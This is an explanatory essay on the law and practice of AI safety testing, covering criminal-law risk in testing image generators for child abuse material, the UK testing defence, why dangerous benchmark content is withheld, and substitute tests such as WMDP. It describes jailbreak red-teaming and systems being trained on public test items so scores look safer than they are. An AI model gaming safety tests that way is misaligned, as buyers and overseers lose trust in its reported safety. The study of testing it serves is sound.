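Once the pictures are destroyed, nobody can check the score against them. Someone has to compare a sample of the automated judge's verdicts with the actual outputs to see whether the judge is accurate. Careful testers keep the outputs so that others can repeat the check, but the American defence requires the tester to destroy the pictures or hand them over.

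In England, the researcher could argue that she kept the image for a legitimate reason. English law also has a defence for people who receive an image without asking for it and don't keep it for an unreasonable time. This second defence seems designed for unwanted messages and would be of little help to someone who had requested such images.

### Showing it to a colleague

Peer review may add another offence. In the United States, sending the file to a colleague may count as distribution, which carries a higher maximum sentence than possession and, under both American provisions, a five-year minimum. Sending it also rules out the defence for possessing fewer than three images. In England, "showing" the picture is enough, so a researcher may commit an offence even if the file never leaves her computer. She could plead a legitimate reason, but she would have to prove it.

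Her employer can be liable too. Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, an organisation commits an offence if one of its senior managers commits it while acting within their authority. A head of research who runs the test personally, or is legally a party to it, could therefore make the organisation guilty. This gives a company's lawyers good reason to veto an image test, even if they think a prosecution is unlikely.

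### Reporting it

US law requires online providers to report apparent child pornography offences, once they know of them, to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house. The fine for a first knowing failure to report can reach $850,000 for the largest providers. Providers don't have to search for such material.

A company that hosts an image generator for the public probably counts as a provider. The statute applies much more clearly to users who create abuse images than to employees who create them in a test, so the company would need legal advice on whether it must report its own test outputs. An independent researcher who runs the model on her own machine isn't a provider and has no federal duty to report. She can report voluntarily, but she would then be telling the authorities that she had produced and kept an illegal image.

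In the United Kingdom, section 66 of the Online Safety Act 2023 places reporting requirements on search services and on services where users share content. An AI service that is neither can fall outside them. The 2026 Act gives ministers the power to extend similar requirements to AI services. Ministers must report their progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026, unless they have already published draft regulations. Those requirements would apply to the service, so they still wouldn't cover what an independent researcher should do with her picture.

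### Why text benchmarks are easier to build

The researcher's legal position in the United States would be much better if she had been testing a chatbot. Federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction, so a written answer cannot qualify. She could ask a chatbot for advice on grooming, record whether it refused and keep the answer without committing a federal child pornography offence.

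Text also carries legal risk, because obscenity law covers writing. In 2021, a federal jury in Texas convicted Thomas Arthur of obscenity offences over a website that published stories about the sexual abuse of children. But he ran a commercial site, so his case is very different from that of a researcher who keeps a chatbot's answers in a restricted folder. Publishing sexualised stories about children in a benchmark would carry a more serious risk.

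UK law covers more kinds of writing. Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it an offence to possess anything that contains advice or guidance on abusing children sexually. It applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the 2026 Act creates a Scottish equivalent that was not yet in force in late August 2026. The wording is broad enough to cover a saved chatbot answer, but a tester can plead a legitimate reason for having it. Making such guidance is not a separate offence, so prosecutors cannot avoid this defence by charging the tester with making it instead.

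The existing English offence does not cover guidance on making synthetic abuse images because, according to the UK government's factsheet, its definition excludes pseudo-photographs and other prohibited images. The 2026 Act extends the law to such guidance, but this change was also not in force in late August. Once it is in force, a tester who asks a chatbot how to make such images and saves a useful answer may need the legitimate-reason defence.

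Publishing text can also be an offence under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, and in 2012 the Court of Appeal held that sending it to one person can count as publication. The Act has a defence for publication in the interests of science or learning, which the law on indecent photographs of children lacks.

Some countries go further. Canadian law covers writing that advocates sexual activity with children or consists mainly of describing it for a sexual purpose. It provides a defence for acts that have a legitimate purpose related to science, medicine, education or art and don't pose an undue risk of harm to children. Australia's federal definition includes written descriptions, and its research defence requires a minister's approval. Chatbot answers that are lawful to keep in California could therefore be a crime to possess in Toronto or Sydney unless one of these defences applied.

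A question about grooming contains no guidance, so researchers can often lawfully share a text benchmark's questions and either keep the answers private or publish only a percentage score. They can share an image benchmark's prompts too, but anyone who runs them on a system with weak safeguards will produce illegal pictures, which human or automated judges then have to examine.

American law on child pornography therefore doesn't explain why some text benchmarks leave out child sexual exploitation when others include it. Researchers may have been cautious because they misunderstood the law, worked in several countries or didn't want their names attached to the subject. These reasons are understandable, but none is a legal ban on testing whether a chatbot will give advice on abuse.

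Legal risk is a much better explanation for gaps in image benchmarks. A tester can still avoid that risk by using a substitute test that produces no illegal output.

### The UK technology testing defence

Ministers proposed the technology testing defence in November 2025, as an amendment to the bill that became the 2026 Act. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) said that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether a model could produce child sexual abuse material, or faced "significant legal risk" if they did. Developers therefore couldn't find out when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked.

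Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images during a test, according to the official record, Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. Developers could already test whether a chatbot refused to give advice, and could use substitutes for illegal images, so the government's press release overstated the problem when it claimed that they couldn't carry out safety testing at all. But the claim was close to true for tests designed to make an image generator produce illegal images.

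The Act doesn't itself protect anyone. Section 111 gives the Secretary of State the power to make regulations, which can then provide a defence for people whom the Secretary of State has authorised to test. It covers activities carried out in the course of testing technology, or in connection with it, for either of two purposes:

- investigating whether someone may have made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material
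- testing whether someone could use the technology to create it.

A researcher has to store and check her results as well as produce them. Because the Act uses the words "in connection with", regulations that follow it closely could protect her at each of these steps. They would be less likely to protect someone who built a library of illegal outputs for other laboratories, because those laboratories would need their own authorisation and the library might not count as part of any particular test.

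#### Offences it can cover

The list in section 112 is longer than ministers first planned. The original bill would have allowed authorised testing only for child sexual abuse image generators. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the new version would also cover extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and advice on grooming.

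For England and Wales, the list includes every offence in the table that applies there. It also includes:

- publishing obscene material
- sending indecent messages over a public network
- possessing extreme pornography
- sharing intimate images
- creating fake intimate images of adults, or asking someone else to create them.

Scotland and Northern Ireland have separate lists, and ministers can change all three by regulations. None of them covers weapons, so the defence couldn't protect a tester who broke the law while checking what information a model could give about pathogens.

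The list also includes a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a child sexual abuse image generator, with a maximum sentence of five years. In its factsheet, the government says the offence won't criminalise AI developers, because it targets people who optimise models for abuse. That seems right for an ordinary image generator, but it is less reassuring for a tester who obtains a model optimised for abuse to study it, or who modifies a model to find out how bad its outputs could become.

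The new offence has defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, but having a legitimate reason is not a defence. An independent tester would therefore need the technology testing defence even to keep a copy of such a model, unless the test counted as work to prevent or investigate crime.

The government's copy of the Act still listed the ban on these generators as not in force in late August 2026, although Mediafax's *Mii de imagini generate de AI cu abuzuri asupra copiilor*, a Romanian news report based on *The Guardian*, treats the ban as already in force.

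#### Who can test, and on what terms

The Secretary of State decides who receives authorisation. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the press release that announced the defence, mentioned AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. Officials can also receive authorisation. The Act does not exclude universities, but the press release did not mention them, and a small academic team may find it hard to meet the conditions.

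The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation and let ministers suspend or withdraw it. They can also let the government charge fees to recover its costs, and make breaking the conditions a criminal offence punishable by a fine. The government promised to consult experts on how to prevent leaks, protect sensitive data and look after the researchers who have to see the material.

Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations before ministers can make them. Parliament doesn't vote on each authorisation, which the government considers an administrative matter. This should make it quicker to approve a new tester or suspend a careless one, but it also gives ministers a good deal of control over who can check the safety of commercial products.

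Only the power to make regulations under section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, and ministers appear to have made none by early October. Until they make regulations and authorise someone, the researcher has the same defences as before.

Even a working scheme might not produce public scores. Section 111 doesn't require testers to publish anything, and the conditions of authorisation could restrict what they disclose. A developer could receive authorisation, find that its model failed badly, fix it and never report the result. The fix would make the model safer, but it wouldn't help a buyer compare that model with another.

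### Whether testing should be compulsory

Child-safety groups welcomed the defence but objected that companies could ignore it. In the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC said that testing "cannot be optional" and called for a legal duty on AI developers to use the new provision. According to Mediafax, the IWF has since also asked for binding rules, which would require developers to build systems that can't easily be used to make abuse images.

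The government has neither agreed to mandatory testing nor ruled it out. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to an MP's question about such testing, the technology minister Narayan (2026) said that "no option is off the table" and pointed to the Online Safety Act and the testing measures already in the bill. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that he told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but that Britain had not announced compulsory testing before release.

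Govender's objection is a good one. A company that suspects its image generator is weak has a commercial reason not to test it, and an optional legal defence doesn't change that. The companies most likely to volunteer are probably those that already take the problem seriously.

Ministers would have to make the regulations before requiring companies to run tests, though, because they can't sensibly order tests that the criminal law still forbids. They would also have to decide what counts as an adequate test, since a company could otherwise comply by sending a few easy prompts.

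### Proposals for an American safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects good-faith testers from prosecution or other legal action. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford University, has argued for a narrow one in federal law for people who test whether AI models will produce child sexual abuse material. Federal prosecutors may well decide not to charge a good-faith tester, but a company can't safely base a testing programme on that, because any current or future prosecutor could decide otherwise.

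An older proposal wouldn't solve this problem. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise not to take legal action against independent researchers for good-faith safety research. They also asked companies to protect these researchers from losing their accounts, since a company's systems may treat their jailbreaks as ordinary abuse. They suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could help decide which researchers qualify, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

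Those commitments would help with most jailbreak research, where the main threats to researchers come from the company itself. But a company can give up only its own claims. It cannot exempt a researcher from federal criminal law, so testing an image generator would carry the same legal risk as before.

Arkansas has put an exemption for testing into state law. The exemption doesn't bind federal prosecutors or other states, so a researcher who is exempt in Arkansas could still face federal charges, or charges in another state, for the same picture. It may therefore be more useful as a model for Congress than as protection for testers.

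OpenAI also put forward a proposal in 2026. Developers have obvious reasons to want legal protection, since their staff run the tests and their managers could face charges. The idea can still be right, but this interest makes its details important. If an exemption covered only developers, no one else could legally check their image generators, and outsiders would still have to take their word for the results.

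Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill in Congress in 2025, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, to encourage developers to search their training data for known abuse images. Removing those images could make a model less able to produce new ones. Developers need legal protection to do the search, and the bill would give limited protection from liability to those who follow federal guidance. But the bill is about images already in a dataset, so it wouldn't settle what a tester may do with a new image that a model has generated.

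The main worry about a safe harbour is that offenders would use it as an excuse. A man caught with thousands of generated abuse images could claim he had been testing the software, and prosecutors would have to prove otherwise. The worry is reasonable, particularly if good faith were the only requirement. Someone could also use a badly written exemption to keep real abuse images by claiming he needed them for comparison.

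Requiring authorisation in advance would deal with most of this, because the man would need a document that named him, the model and the place of testing. Congress could also limit the protection to newly generated images, require secure storage, set a date for deletion and exclude anyone who shared the images outside the approved team. The British scheme has the right basic structure for these limits, but how well it works will depend on its regulations.

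Authorisation takes time and money, and the government may favour large companies it already knows. A graduate student who notices a serious weakness in a popular image generator is unlikely to have approval already. These drawbacks seem acceptable for image tests, because careless handling of the results could harm real children. They would be much harder to justify for text, where a researcher can learn a good deal without producing anything illegal.

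### The European Union's ban

The European Union has amended the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, to ban AI practices that involve generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. It gives companies a stronger reason to test what their image generators will produce, but the Act does not permit them to break national criminal law in doing so.

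The Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a system on the market or into service, so a developer that tests an unreleased image generator in its own laboratory should fall outside the ban. This exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

The law is less clear about an independent researcher who tests a product already on sale. The exclusion for unreleased systems no longer applies, and a separate exclusion covers only systems built and used solely for scientific research. Her test would breach the ban only if it counted as a prohibited use. A European tester would want guidance on this before December, especially if she works for a company rather than as a private individual.

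A 2011 EU directive requires member states to punish the production and possession of child sexual abuse material, including realistic images of children who don't exist. But it covers only conduct "without right", and according to its introductory text, member states may therefore provide a defence for scientific or similar purposes. States may also exempt some synthetic images that a person makes and keeps solely for private use, provided no real abuse material was used to make them and there is no risk of their spreading. A company's test results would probably not count as private use.

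Researchers in Paris and Berlin could therefore run the same test on the same model and face different criminal risks. The EU ban does not remove that difference, so a team with members in several countries has to check each country's law before anyone generates, stores or opens a picture.

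## Why dangerous questions and results are withheld even where testing is lawful

Asking a chatbot about biological weapons doesn't create a weapon, so a tester who collects the answers usually runs much less legal risk than one who makes an image generator produce abuse pictures. Yet some specialist biology tests are almost entirely private. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) has 107 tasks that check whether AI systems detect hidden dangers in biological research without refusing legitimate work, and only two are public.

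Testers worry that publishing their questions and results could help someone build a weapon. They also worry that developers will train systems on the questions, which can raise scores without making the systems safer. The danger to the public is greatest for biological weapons, but developers can train on questions about any hazard.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the security worry an "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011). The term means the risk that true information, whether already spread or only potentially spread, may cause harm or help someone cause it. Because the information must be true, a chatbot's false claims about a pathogen don't count, however confident they are.

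Bostrom distinguished several forms of information hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable person can sometimes work out the details alone. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public. An attacker has to search through many ways to do harm to find a good one, so a list of what most worries experts could save him a lot of time.

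*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to biology and gave two historical examples. When governments renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that Western powers thought them useful and began developing its own. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological programme. In both cases, people trying to prevent attacks gave someone else the idea without publishing any technical detail.

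They also suggested ways to judge how dangerous a piece of information is, mainly by asking how much harm it would let someone do beyond what widely available information already allows. If an attacker needs several pieces of information, the hardest one to discover is the most dangerous to publish. This is a better guide than how alarming a subject sounds, since a dull laboratory detail that an attacker lacks may enable more harm than a textbook fact about a terrible disease.

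*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) brought the argument into AI testing. It warned that test results could reveal new offensive technologies and encourage investment in weapons programmes, and that someone could train a model on the test questions to make it better at the dangerous tasks they describe.

### What each kind of publication could give an attacker

After testing models on biology, a tester could publish the questions, the correct answers, the models' answers, or a ranking of the models by how much they helped. These carry quite different risks, though people often discuss them together as "the benchmark".

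A good question from an expert can show which step of a process is difficult or which precaution someone would need to get round, even though questions usually give away less than other benchmark material. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio with 542 prompts, all written by 15 specialists with doctorates. Models should refuse 398 of these prompts and answer the other 144, which are harmless. The 398 amount to a list of what specialists find worrying, so publishing them would create an attention hazard even if every fact in them were already public. The risk is smaller for ClearHarm's public weapons questions, because a commercial chatbot wrote them and an attacker could ask it for similar ones.

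Correct answers are much more dangerous. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, pointed out that an ordinary question-and-answer test on bioterrorism would amount to a public "FAQ". He proposed publishing the questions with hashed answers. A hash function turns a text into a string of characters that nobody can feasibly turn back into the text. A developer would hash its model's answer the same way and check whether the strings matched, so it could confirm a correct answer without being able to read one its model didn't know.

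Hashing works only if each question has a single exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, because changing one character changes the whole hash. Jailbreak benchmarks could therefore make little use of it, since they mostly ask for free text and no two systems will word an answer identically. An attacker can also hash guesses until one matches. Bricman's remedy is a deliberately slow function that takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary computer. Trying 10,000 guesses would then take about a week, but an attacker whose language model put the right answer among its first 100 guesses would need less than two hours.

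A model's answer may be right, wrong or partly right, and an attacker without training may be unable to tell which. That uncertainty gives some protection, since he could waste months on a method that doesn't work. A benchmark that published the answer with an expert's rating would remove the uncertainty. Publishing the prompt as well would show him how to get more answers like it. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, therefore withholds highly dangerous complete answers and the full text of high-risk prompts from its public release.

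An attacker can learn from a ranking which system to ask, even though the ranking contains no biology. Marshall and colleagues call this danger "model shopping", but they still rank 52 models by name and run a public tracker of refusals. They share the prompts only on request, with organisations that have a record in AI safety research. They also withhold the subject of one theme that most of the models answered every time.

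The results suggest that the ranking would help an attacker fairly little. Models' refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%, and the most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 prompts. Adding five more models raised the number of prompts answered by at least one model only to 388. Even without a published ranking, someone who tried a handful of older or openly downloadable models would soon find one that answered almost everything.

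However, Marshall and colleagues recorded only whether a model gave the substance of the requested answer, not whether the answer was accurate. A permissive model that is poor at biology is less useful to an attacker than a slightly stricter one that is very good at it. The researchers also plan to score the quality of answers. Buyers and regulators could then judge the danger much better, but a public ranking on that score would also be a better guide for someone choosing a model to misuse.

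### Export controls, treaties and classified data

Some evaluators also cite legal limits on what they can publish. Export controls can apply to technical information as well as goods. Before releasing the 4,157 multiple-choice questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) removed sensitive material to comply with American export rules. Outside lawyers assessed the release against the rules on arms and on civilian goods with military uses.

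The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, warns that researchers could accidentally break national security laws or breach the Biological Weapons Convention by studying whether AI assists weapons development or publishing what they find. The convention binds governments, so in practice researchers would have to worry about the national laws that implement it. The review describes the risk as especially high for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Relevant data, particularly on how states use AI, is also often classified.

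These rules are not a general ban on asking chatbots about pathogens. A researcher who records that a system refused 90 out of 100 questions has disclosed no technical data. The rules matter much more for detailed answers and for experiments with people in a laboratory.

Export controls and secrecy classification also suit biology rather badly. Lewis and colleagues note that the Dutch government tried to apply export controls to research that made a bird flu virus more contagious, and that critics consider both methods inappropriate for the life sciences. Much biological knowledge has both good and bad uses and builds on work that is already public, so a lawyer can't easily define which part is dangerous. A cautious team may remove more than the law requires, because nobody can tell it exactly what the law covers.

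### Training on the test

Withholding the questions also prevents developers from training on them, which can make the score misleading. Suppose a system gives harmful answers to 20% of all dangerous requests, and its developer trains it to refuse the 100 requests in a public benchmark. If it learns only to recognise those 100, its measured rate falls to zero while its rate on all other dangerous requests stays at 20%. A buyer could not tell this from the perfect score.

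Developers may train a model on published tests by accident, because training data includes huge amounts of text from the web. They may also do it deliberately. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars detected official tests and ran more cleanly during them.

Maple and colleagues have the same worry about everything else a benchmark team might publish. If they named the models in their automated judge, a developer could tune its system to score well with that judge without meeting the safety standard behind it. If they published the attacks, a developer could train its system to refuse anything written in a similar style, including harmless requests. They therefore publish the judge's scoring rules and error rates but withhold its component models and instructions, and they don't say which attacks they used.

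It is hard to tell how much training on public tests has inflated safety scores. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), one model built to screen prompts scored 57.2 percentage points lower on new private prompts than on published ones. But the new prompts also disguised their purpose more, so they may have been harder. Part of any drop on new prompts may also come from sensitivity to wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), models sometimes failed a reworded question after passing the original, as one would expect if they had memorised it, but in many other cases they failed the original and passed the reworded version.

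A fairer check is to compare a model's results on prompts that developers may have seen with its results on similar prompts that they haven't. Marshall and colleagues withheld a set of prompts for this comparison because they intend to give developers access to the rest. If a model later refused 95% of the shared prompts but only 70% of the withheld ones, the most likely explanation would be that it had been trained on the shared prompts.

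One weakness of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark is that its seed prompts come from AILuminate's practice set, not from the private official one. A system trained on those prompts would probably refuse more of the plain seeds. This would lower its plain rate and, if the training didn't also help against attacks, widen its resilience gap. The system could then look fragile under attack partly because training had improved its plain result. Maple and colleagues intend to take future seeds from the official set.

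### What MLCommons decided to publish

When MLCommons released its jailbreak results in October 2026, Maple and colleagues explained how they had decided what to leave out. They treated every decision to publish as irreversible, since nobody can recall a published result. They also judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause and not by the harm it would typically cause. For each hazard category, they considered:

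- how severe the harm would be
- how far it could spread
- whether anyone could reverse it
- whether the content has a lawful purpose
- whether attackers are held back mainly by a lack of information or by a lack of materials
- how sophisticated the likely attackers are.

They give no formula for combining these criteria, so the list explains their decisions without letting an outsider predict the next one.

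The weapons category did badly on several of them. An attack could be catastrophic and hard to contain, and specialised knowledge is one of the main things that would-be attackers lack. Chatbots' answers, and a table showing which chatbot gives the best ones, would matter less if attackers lacked only materials. Maple and colleagues expect a single rate for all the tested systems combined to remain the most detailed weapons result that MLCommons publishes.

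The case for withholding the weapons ranking is weaker than the case for withholding prompts and answers. All eight systems are free to download, so an attacker could try each of them, and a ranking would save him at most seven attempts. But a developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so a published weakness would remain useful to attackers for years. Because the potential harm is so great, even a small benefit to an attacker may justify withholding the ranking, though doing so puts buyers at a considerable disadvantage.

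Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny because Maple and colleagues consider it the only category whose content has no lawful purpose. The child-safety experts they consulted said that results for each system would be valuable to organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation, and MLCommons now expects to publish such results in future releases.

Maple and colleagues don't explain what those organisations would do with the results. Presumably, a charity could press the developer of the weakest system to fix it, and investigators could learn which systems to look out for. An offender could use the same results to choose a system, and he would need no laboratory to use its output. The experts evidently thought the benefits outweighed this risk. That seems reasonable, partly because an offender can test several chatbots in an afternoon, while a charity may be unable to run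 a proper test.

At a member organisation's suggestion, MLCommons will publish a system's result for a single category only with a margin of error, because a false claim that a company's product assists child abusers would be serious. The October release couldn't meet this condition, so it withholds all single-category results, including those for hate and defamation.

The published results use 11 attacks on each of 24 seed requests, which gives 264 attacked prompts per category for each system. If a system failed on 15% of them and the prompts were all independent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way. But the prompts are variations on the same 24 requests. If the results depended entirely on the underlying request, the margin would be about 14 points, and the true rate could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 30%. Neither margin accounts for the judge's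 mistakes. Maple and colleagues say they can't yet include these because the judge returns only "unsafe" or "not unsafe", with no measure of confidence.

The two missing results look identical in the October report, but MLCommons intends to publish only one of them eventually. A better judge and more seeds would allow it to publish how each system handles child sexual exploitation, but wouldn't change its policy of withholding the weapons results.

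### The case for publishing more

Secrecy makes errors harder to find. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins didn't neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because there was no treatment. Lewis and colleagues argue that this also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, their findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins contradicted the original claims, which had stood for longer because few people could check them.

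A benchmark's judge can likewise mistake harmless biology for weapons advice, and an outsider who sees only a percentage cannot tell. Public debate suffers too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the lack of evidence adds to already substantial uncertainty about how much AI increases biological and chemical risks. Secrecy therefore makes it harder to judge how much information needs to be withheld. Li and colleagues published their questions partly because they thought private tests were holding back research on making models less dangerous.

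Buyers lose out because of the missing results and also because the release omits the commercial systems that many of them use. Protecting the prompts is one reason for that omission. Maple and colleagues tested only open-weight systems partly because they could control what happened to the prompts, whereas a company that runs a commercial chatbot on its own servers could keep a copy of every question it receives.

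BioTIER shows that testers can compare named systems, including commercial ones, on biology while withholding most of the prompts from the public. It used plain requests in English and no jailbreaks, so it doesn't settle whether a ranking under attack would be equally safe to publish. Its results go out of date quickly, and a buyer with an old table could easily pick the wrong model. Between May and July 2026, the refusal rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell by 15 percentage points.

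Critics of secrecy also argue that a capable attacker can write the questions himself, which is true of a trained virologist, who already knows what to ask. Lewis and colleagues answer that it depends on who the attackers are. Publishing something easy to discover does little harm and helps defenders if the attackers are few and highly skilled, but if they are many and unskilled, most of them might never have discovered it alone. Much of the worry about chatbots concerns people who lack expertise, so the critics' argument is weakest in the case that matters most. It is still a good argument against hiding simple questions that any newspaper reader could think of.

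Conspicuous secrecy can also draw attention to what is withheld. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may conclude that it is valuable. Marshall and colleagues face a version of this problem. Readers now know that their hidden theme is a dangerous subject on which most models refuse nothing, and some may go looking for it. Leaving the theme out of the paper would have avoided this, but it would also have concealed a serious weakness across the industry. Reporting the weakness without identifying the theme seems a sensible compromise, especially as developers who obtain the prompts can find out what it is.

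### Controlled access and its limits

The usual answer to these objections is to let a few trusted people see everything. MLCommons does this with its full records, and *BioDisclose* sets out terms for such access. Applicants must state their purpose, their institutional affiliation and how they will handle the data. They must agree not to pass the material on, use it to make a model more capable or reproduce sensitive parts in public. They may receive only as much as their research requires.

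Lewis and colleagues recommend verifying who sees hazardous information as one of several options between full openness and full secrecy. Giving verified researchers access would let people other than the benchmark's makers catch a faulty judge or a biased set of prompts. It would also have helped in the botulinum case, where the main problem was that too few laboratories could check the claim.

But deciding whom to trust is difficult. Marshall and colleagues discuss this problem for a different proposal, which would let verified scientists ask models about sensitive biology. People can share their login details or fake their credentials, and institutions vary in how well they supervise their staff. Even a perfect identity check can't establish what someone intends. The same problems apply to sharing a benchmark's files. The rules may also favour established institutions, as with authorisation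 to test image generators, and no agreement can undo a leak.

An audit is useful only if someone independent carries it out. By October 2026, outside checks of the MLCommons evidence had included one consortium member's review of how the attacks worked. That is better than no review, but a member isn't independent, and checking the attacks doesn't establish whether the judge scored the answers correctly.

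Even a fully independent auditor would have trouble settling a dispute in public. If she thought the judge had wrongly marked an answer about pathogens as harmless, she couldn't publish the answer to prove it. She could publish how often she disagreed with the judge in each category without revealing any biology. Buyers would then know how far to trust the pooled rate for weapons, but not which system to avoid.

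## Substitute tests that avoid illegal or dangerous output

A tester can avoid producing abuse images or weapons advice by measuring something harmless instead. Researchers have given language models multiple-choice questions about biology that stop short of weapons work, and have checked whether an image generator can draw a child wearing glasses. They can publish the results in full, and others can repeat the tests. But because the tested output is harmless, the results are useful only if they also hold for the harmful output it replaces.

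### When a result carries over

Car makers can trust crash-test dummies because researchers compared them with donated human bodies in staged collisions. A substitute test for AI systems needs a similar comparison, in which researchers measure both the substitute and the real harm on several systems and find that the systems that do badly on one also do badly on the other.

The law usually forbids comparing a substitute test with a test that produces real child sexual abuse images, and for biological weapons the comparison would require collecting dangerous answers. Most designers therefore argue that their substitute is similar enough to the real harm. That argument may be good, but it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

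A substitute test can also stop matching what it stands in for once developers start optimizing for it. If a developer deleted every picture of glasses from its training data, its image generator would do very well on the glasses test but be no safer for children.

A substitute test gives false comfort if a system passes it but would fail on the real harm, and it raises a false alarm if a safe system fails it. A website that screens uploaded files may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one dangerous file, but a buyer choosing between two chatbots needs both error rates to be low.

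### WMDP: knowledge close to the hazard

Li and colleagues released WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, in March 2024. Each question has four answer choices, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The first version had 1,520 questions on biology.

The team dropped any question that specialists flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists then checked each biology and chemistry question. The team withheld 122 biology questions in all. According to release notes reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a software index, the team dropped some others a few weeks later because people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI had pointed out that these questions had too little potential for misuse. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from language models, gives the current number of biology questions as about 1,270. They are close enough to weapons work to be relevant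 but harmless enough to publish.

Li and colleagues began to check whether this middle band can stand in for the dangerous part. They tested two freely downloadable models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on the 122 withheld questions before and after removing hazardous knowledge from the models. Each time, accuracy was similar to that on the public questions.

That supports WMDP as a measure of dangerous knowledge, but there were only four comparisons. The withheld questions also came from the same project and had the same format, so a model that was good at this kind of exam would do well on both sets even if it was little help in a laboratory. The Virology Capabilities Test and laboratory trials come closer to measuring practical skill.

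Before the removal, two models from 2023, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored 65.5% and 76.3% on WMDP's biology questions. Current systems are far more capable and presumably score higher, which leaves little room for WMDP to distinguish between them. It is probably more useful now for checking whether a removal method works. *Distinguishable Deletion* used it this way in 2026, again with Zephyr-7B.

A WMDP score doesn't measure refusals. Testers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four options and count the highest as its choice. The model has no opportunity to refuse because it doesn't write an answer.

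This can put systems in the wrong order. Suppose that, under attack, System A responds to 1% of dangerous questions and knows the answers to 85% of them, while System B responds to 80% and knows the answers to 50%. If knowing and responding are independent, the share of questions that get a correct answer is:

- System A: 0.01 × 0.85 = 0.85%
- System B: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

A knowledge test would rank System A as more dangerous. The independence assumption may not hold for real systems, since a developer may train its system to refuse requests on the subjects where its knowledge is strongest. That would make the knowledge score even more misleading.

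Li and colleagues compared refusal with the removal of hazardous knowledge in a very small trial. Yi-34B refused two slightly altered WMDP questions, one on biology and one on cybersecurity, but an automated jailbreak soon extracted the answers. After the researchers removed the hazardous knowledge, the same attack produced only gibberish. Removing knowledge may therefore protect against jailbreaks better than refusal training does, although two questions are very little evidence. Li and colleagues concede that removal doesn't prevent someone from retraining a downloadable model to restore the knowledge. Removal also erased much of the models' knowledge of introductory virology, which a medical student would want.

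A high WMDP score is more likely to be a false alarm than proof of danger, at least for a chatbot that reliably refuses harmful requests. A low score can also mislead if the chatbot has web search, because it can look up facts it doesn't remember.

### Refusal-only tests

A refusal-only test records only whether a chatbot declines a request. The tester can cut the answer off after a sentence or two, record whether the chatbot refused, and delete the text. She doesn't need a virologist to mark the results, and she collects a much smaller amount of dangerous material. This substitute is the closest to an ordinary jailbreak benchmark because she can apply the same attacks to the same requests.

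A tester who checks only whether a response starts with a refusal has to assume that a system which doesn't refuse gives real help, and that one which starts by refusing doesn't go on to help anyway. StrongREJECT's scoring avoids the first assumption.

Suppose a chatbot refuses 80 of 100 jailbreak requests about biological weapons. Counting only refusals gives a failure rate of 20%. If only 5 of the other 20 answers contain anything useful, the rate of useful answers, which is the one that matters, is 5%. But if 10 of the 80 refusals are apologies followed by a useful answer, that rate rises to 15%. The tester could distinguish these cases only by reading the complete answers, which she was trying to avoid.

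For biology, a substitute test is probably more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a real danger, because giving correct and complete advice on a difficult technical subject is much harder than failing to refuse. An answer about child sexual exploitation, however, can be harmful without technical skill. In some countries, a sexualised description of a child is abuse material even if it is badly written, and simple advice on grooming could help an offender.

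The requests can also cause errors. *LJ-Bench* assumes that everyone who asks its questions intends harm, though it acknowledges that people also ask about crime for academic, legal and educational reasons. That assumption is defensible in a safety test, but a score that counts only refusals as success would penalise a chatbot for answering a criminology student.

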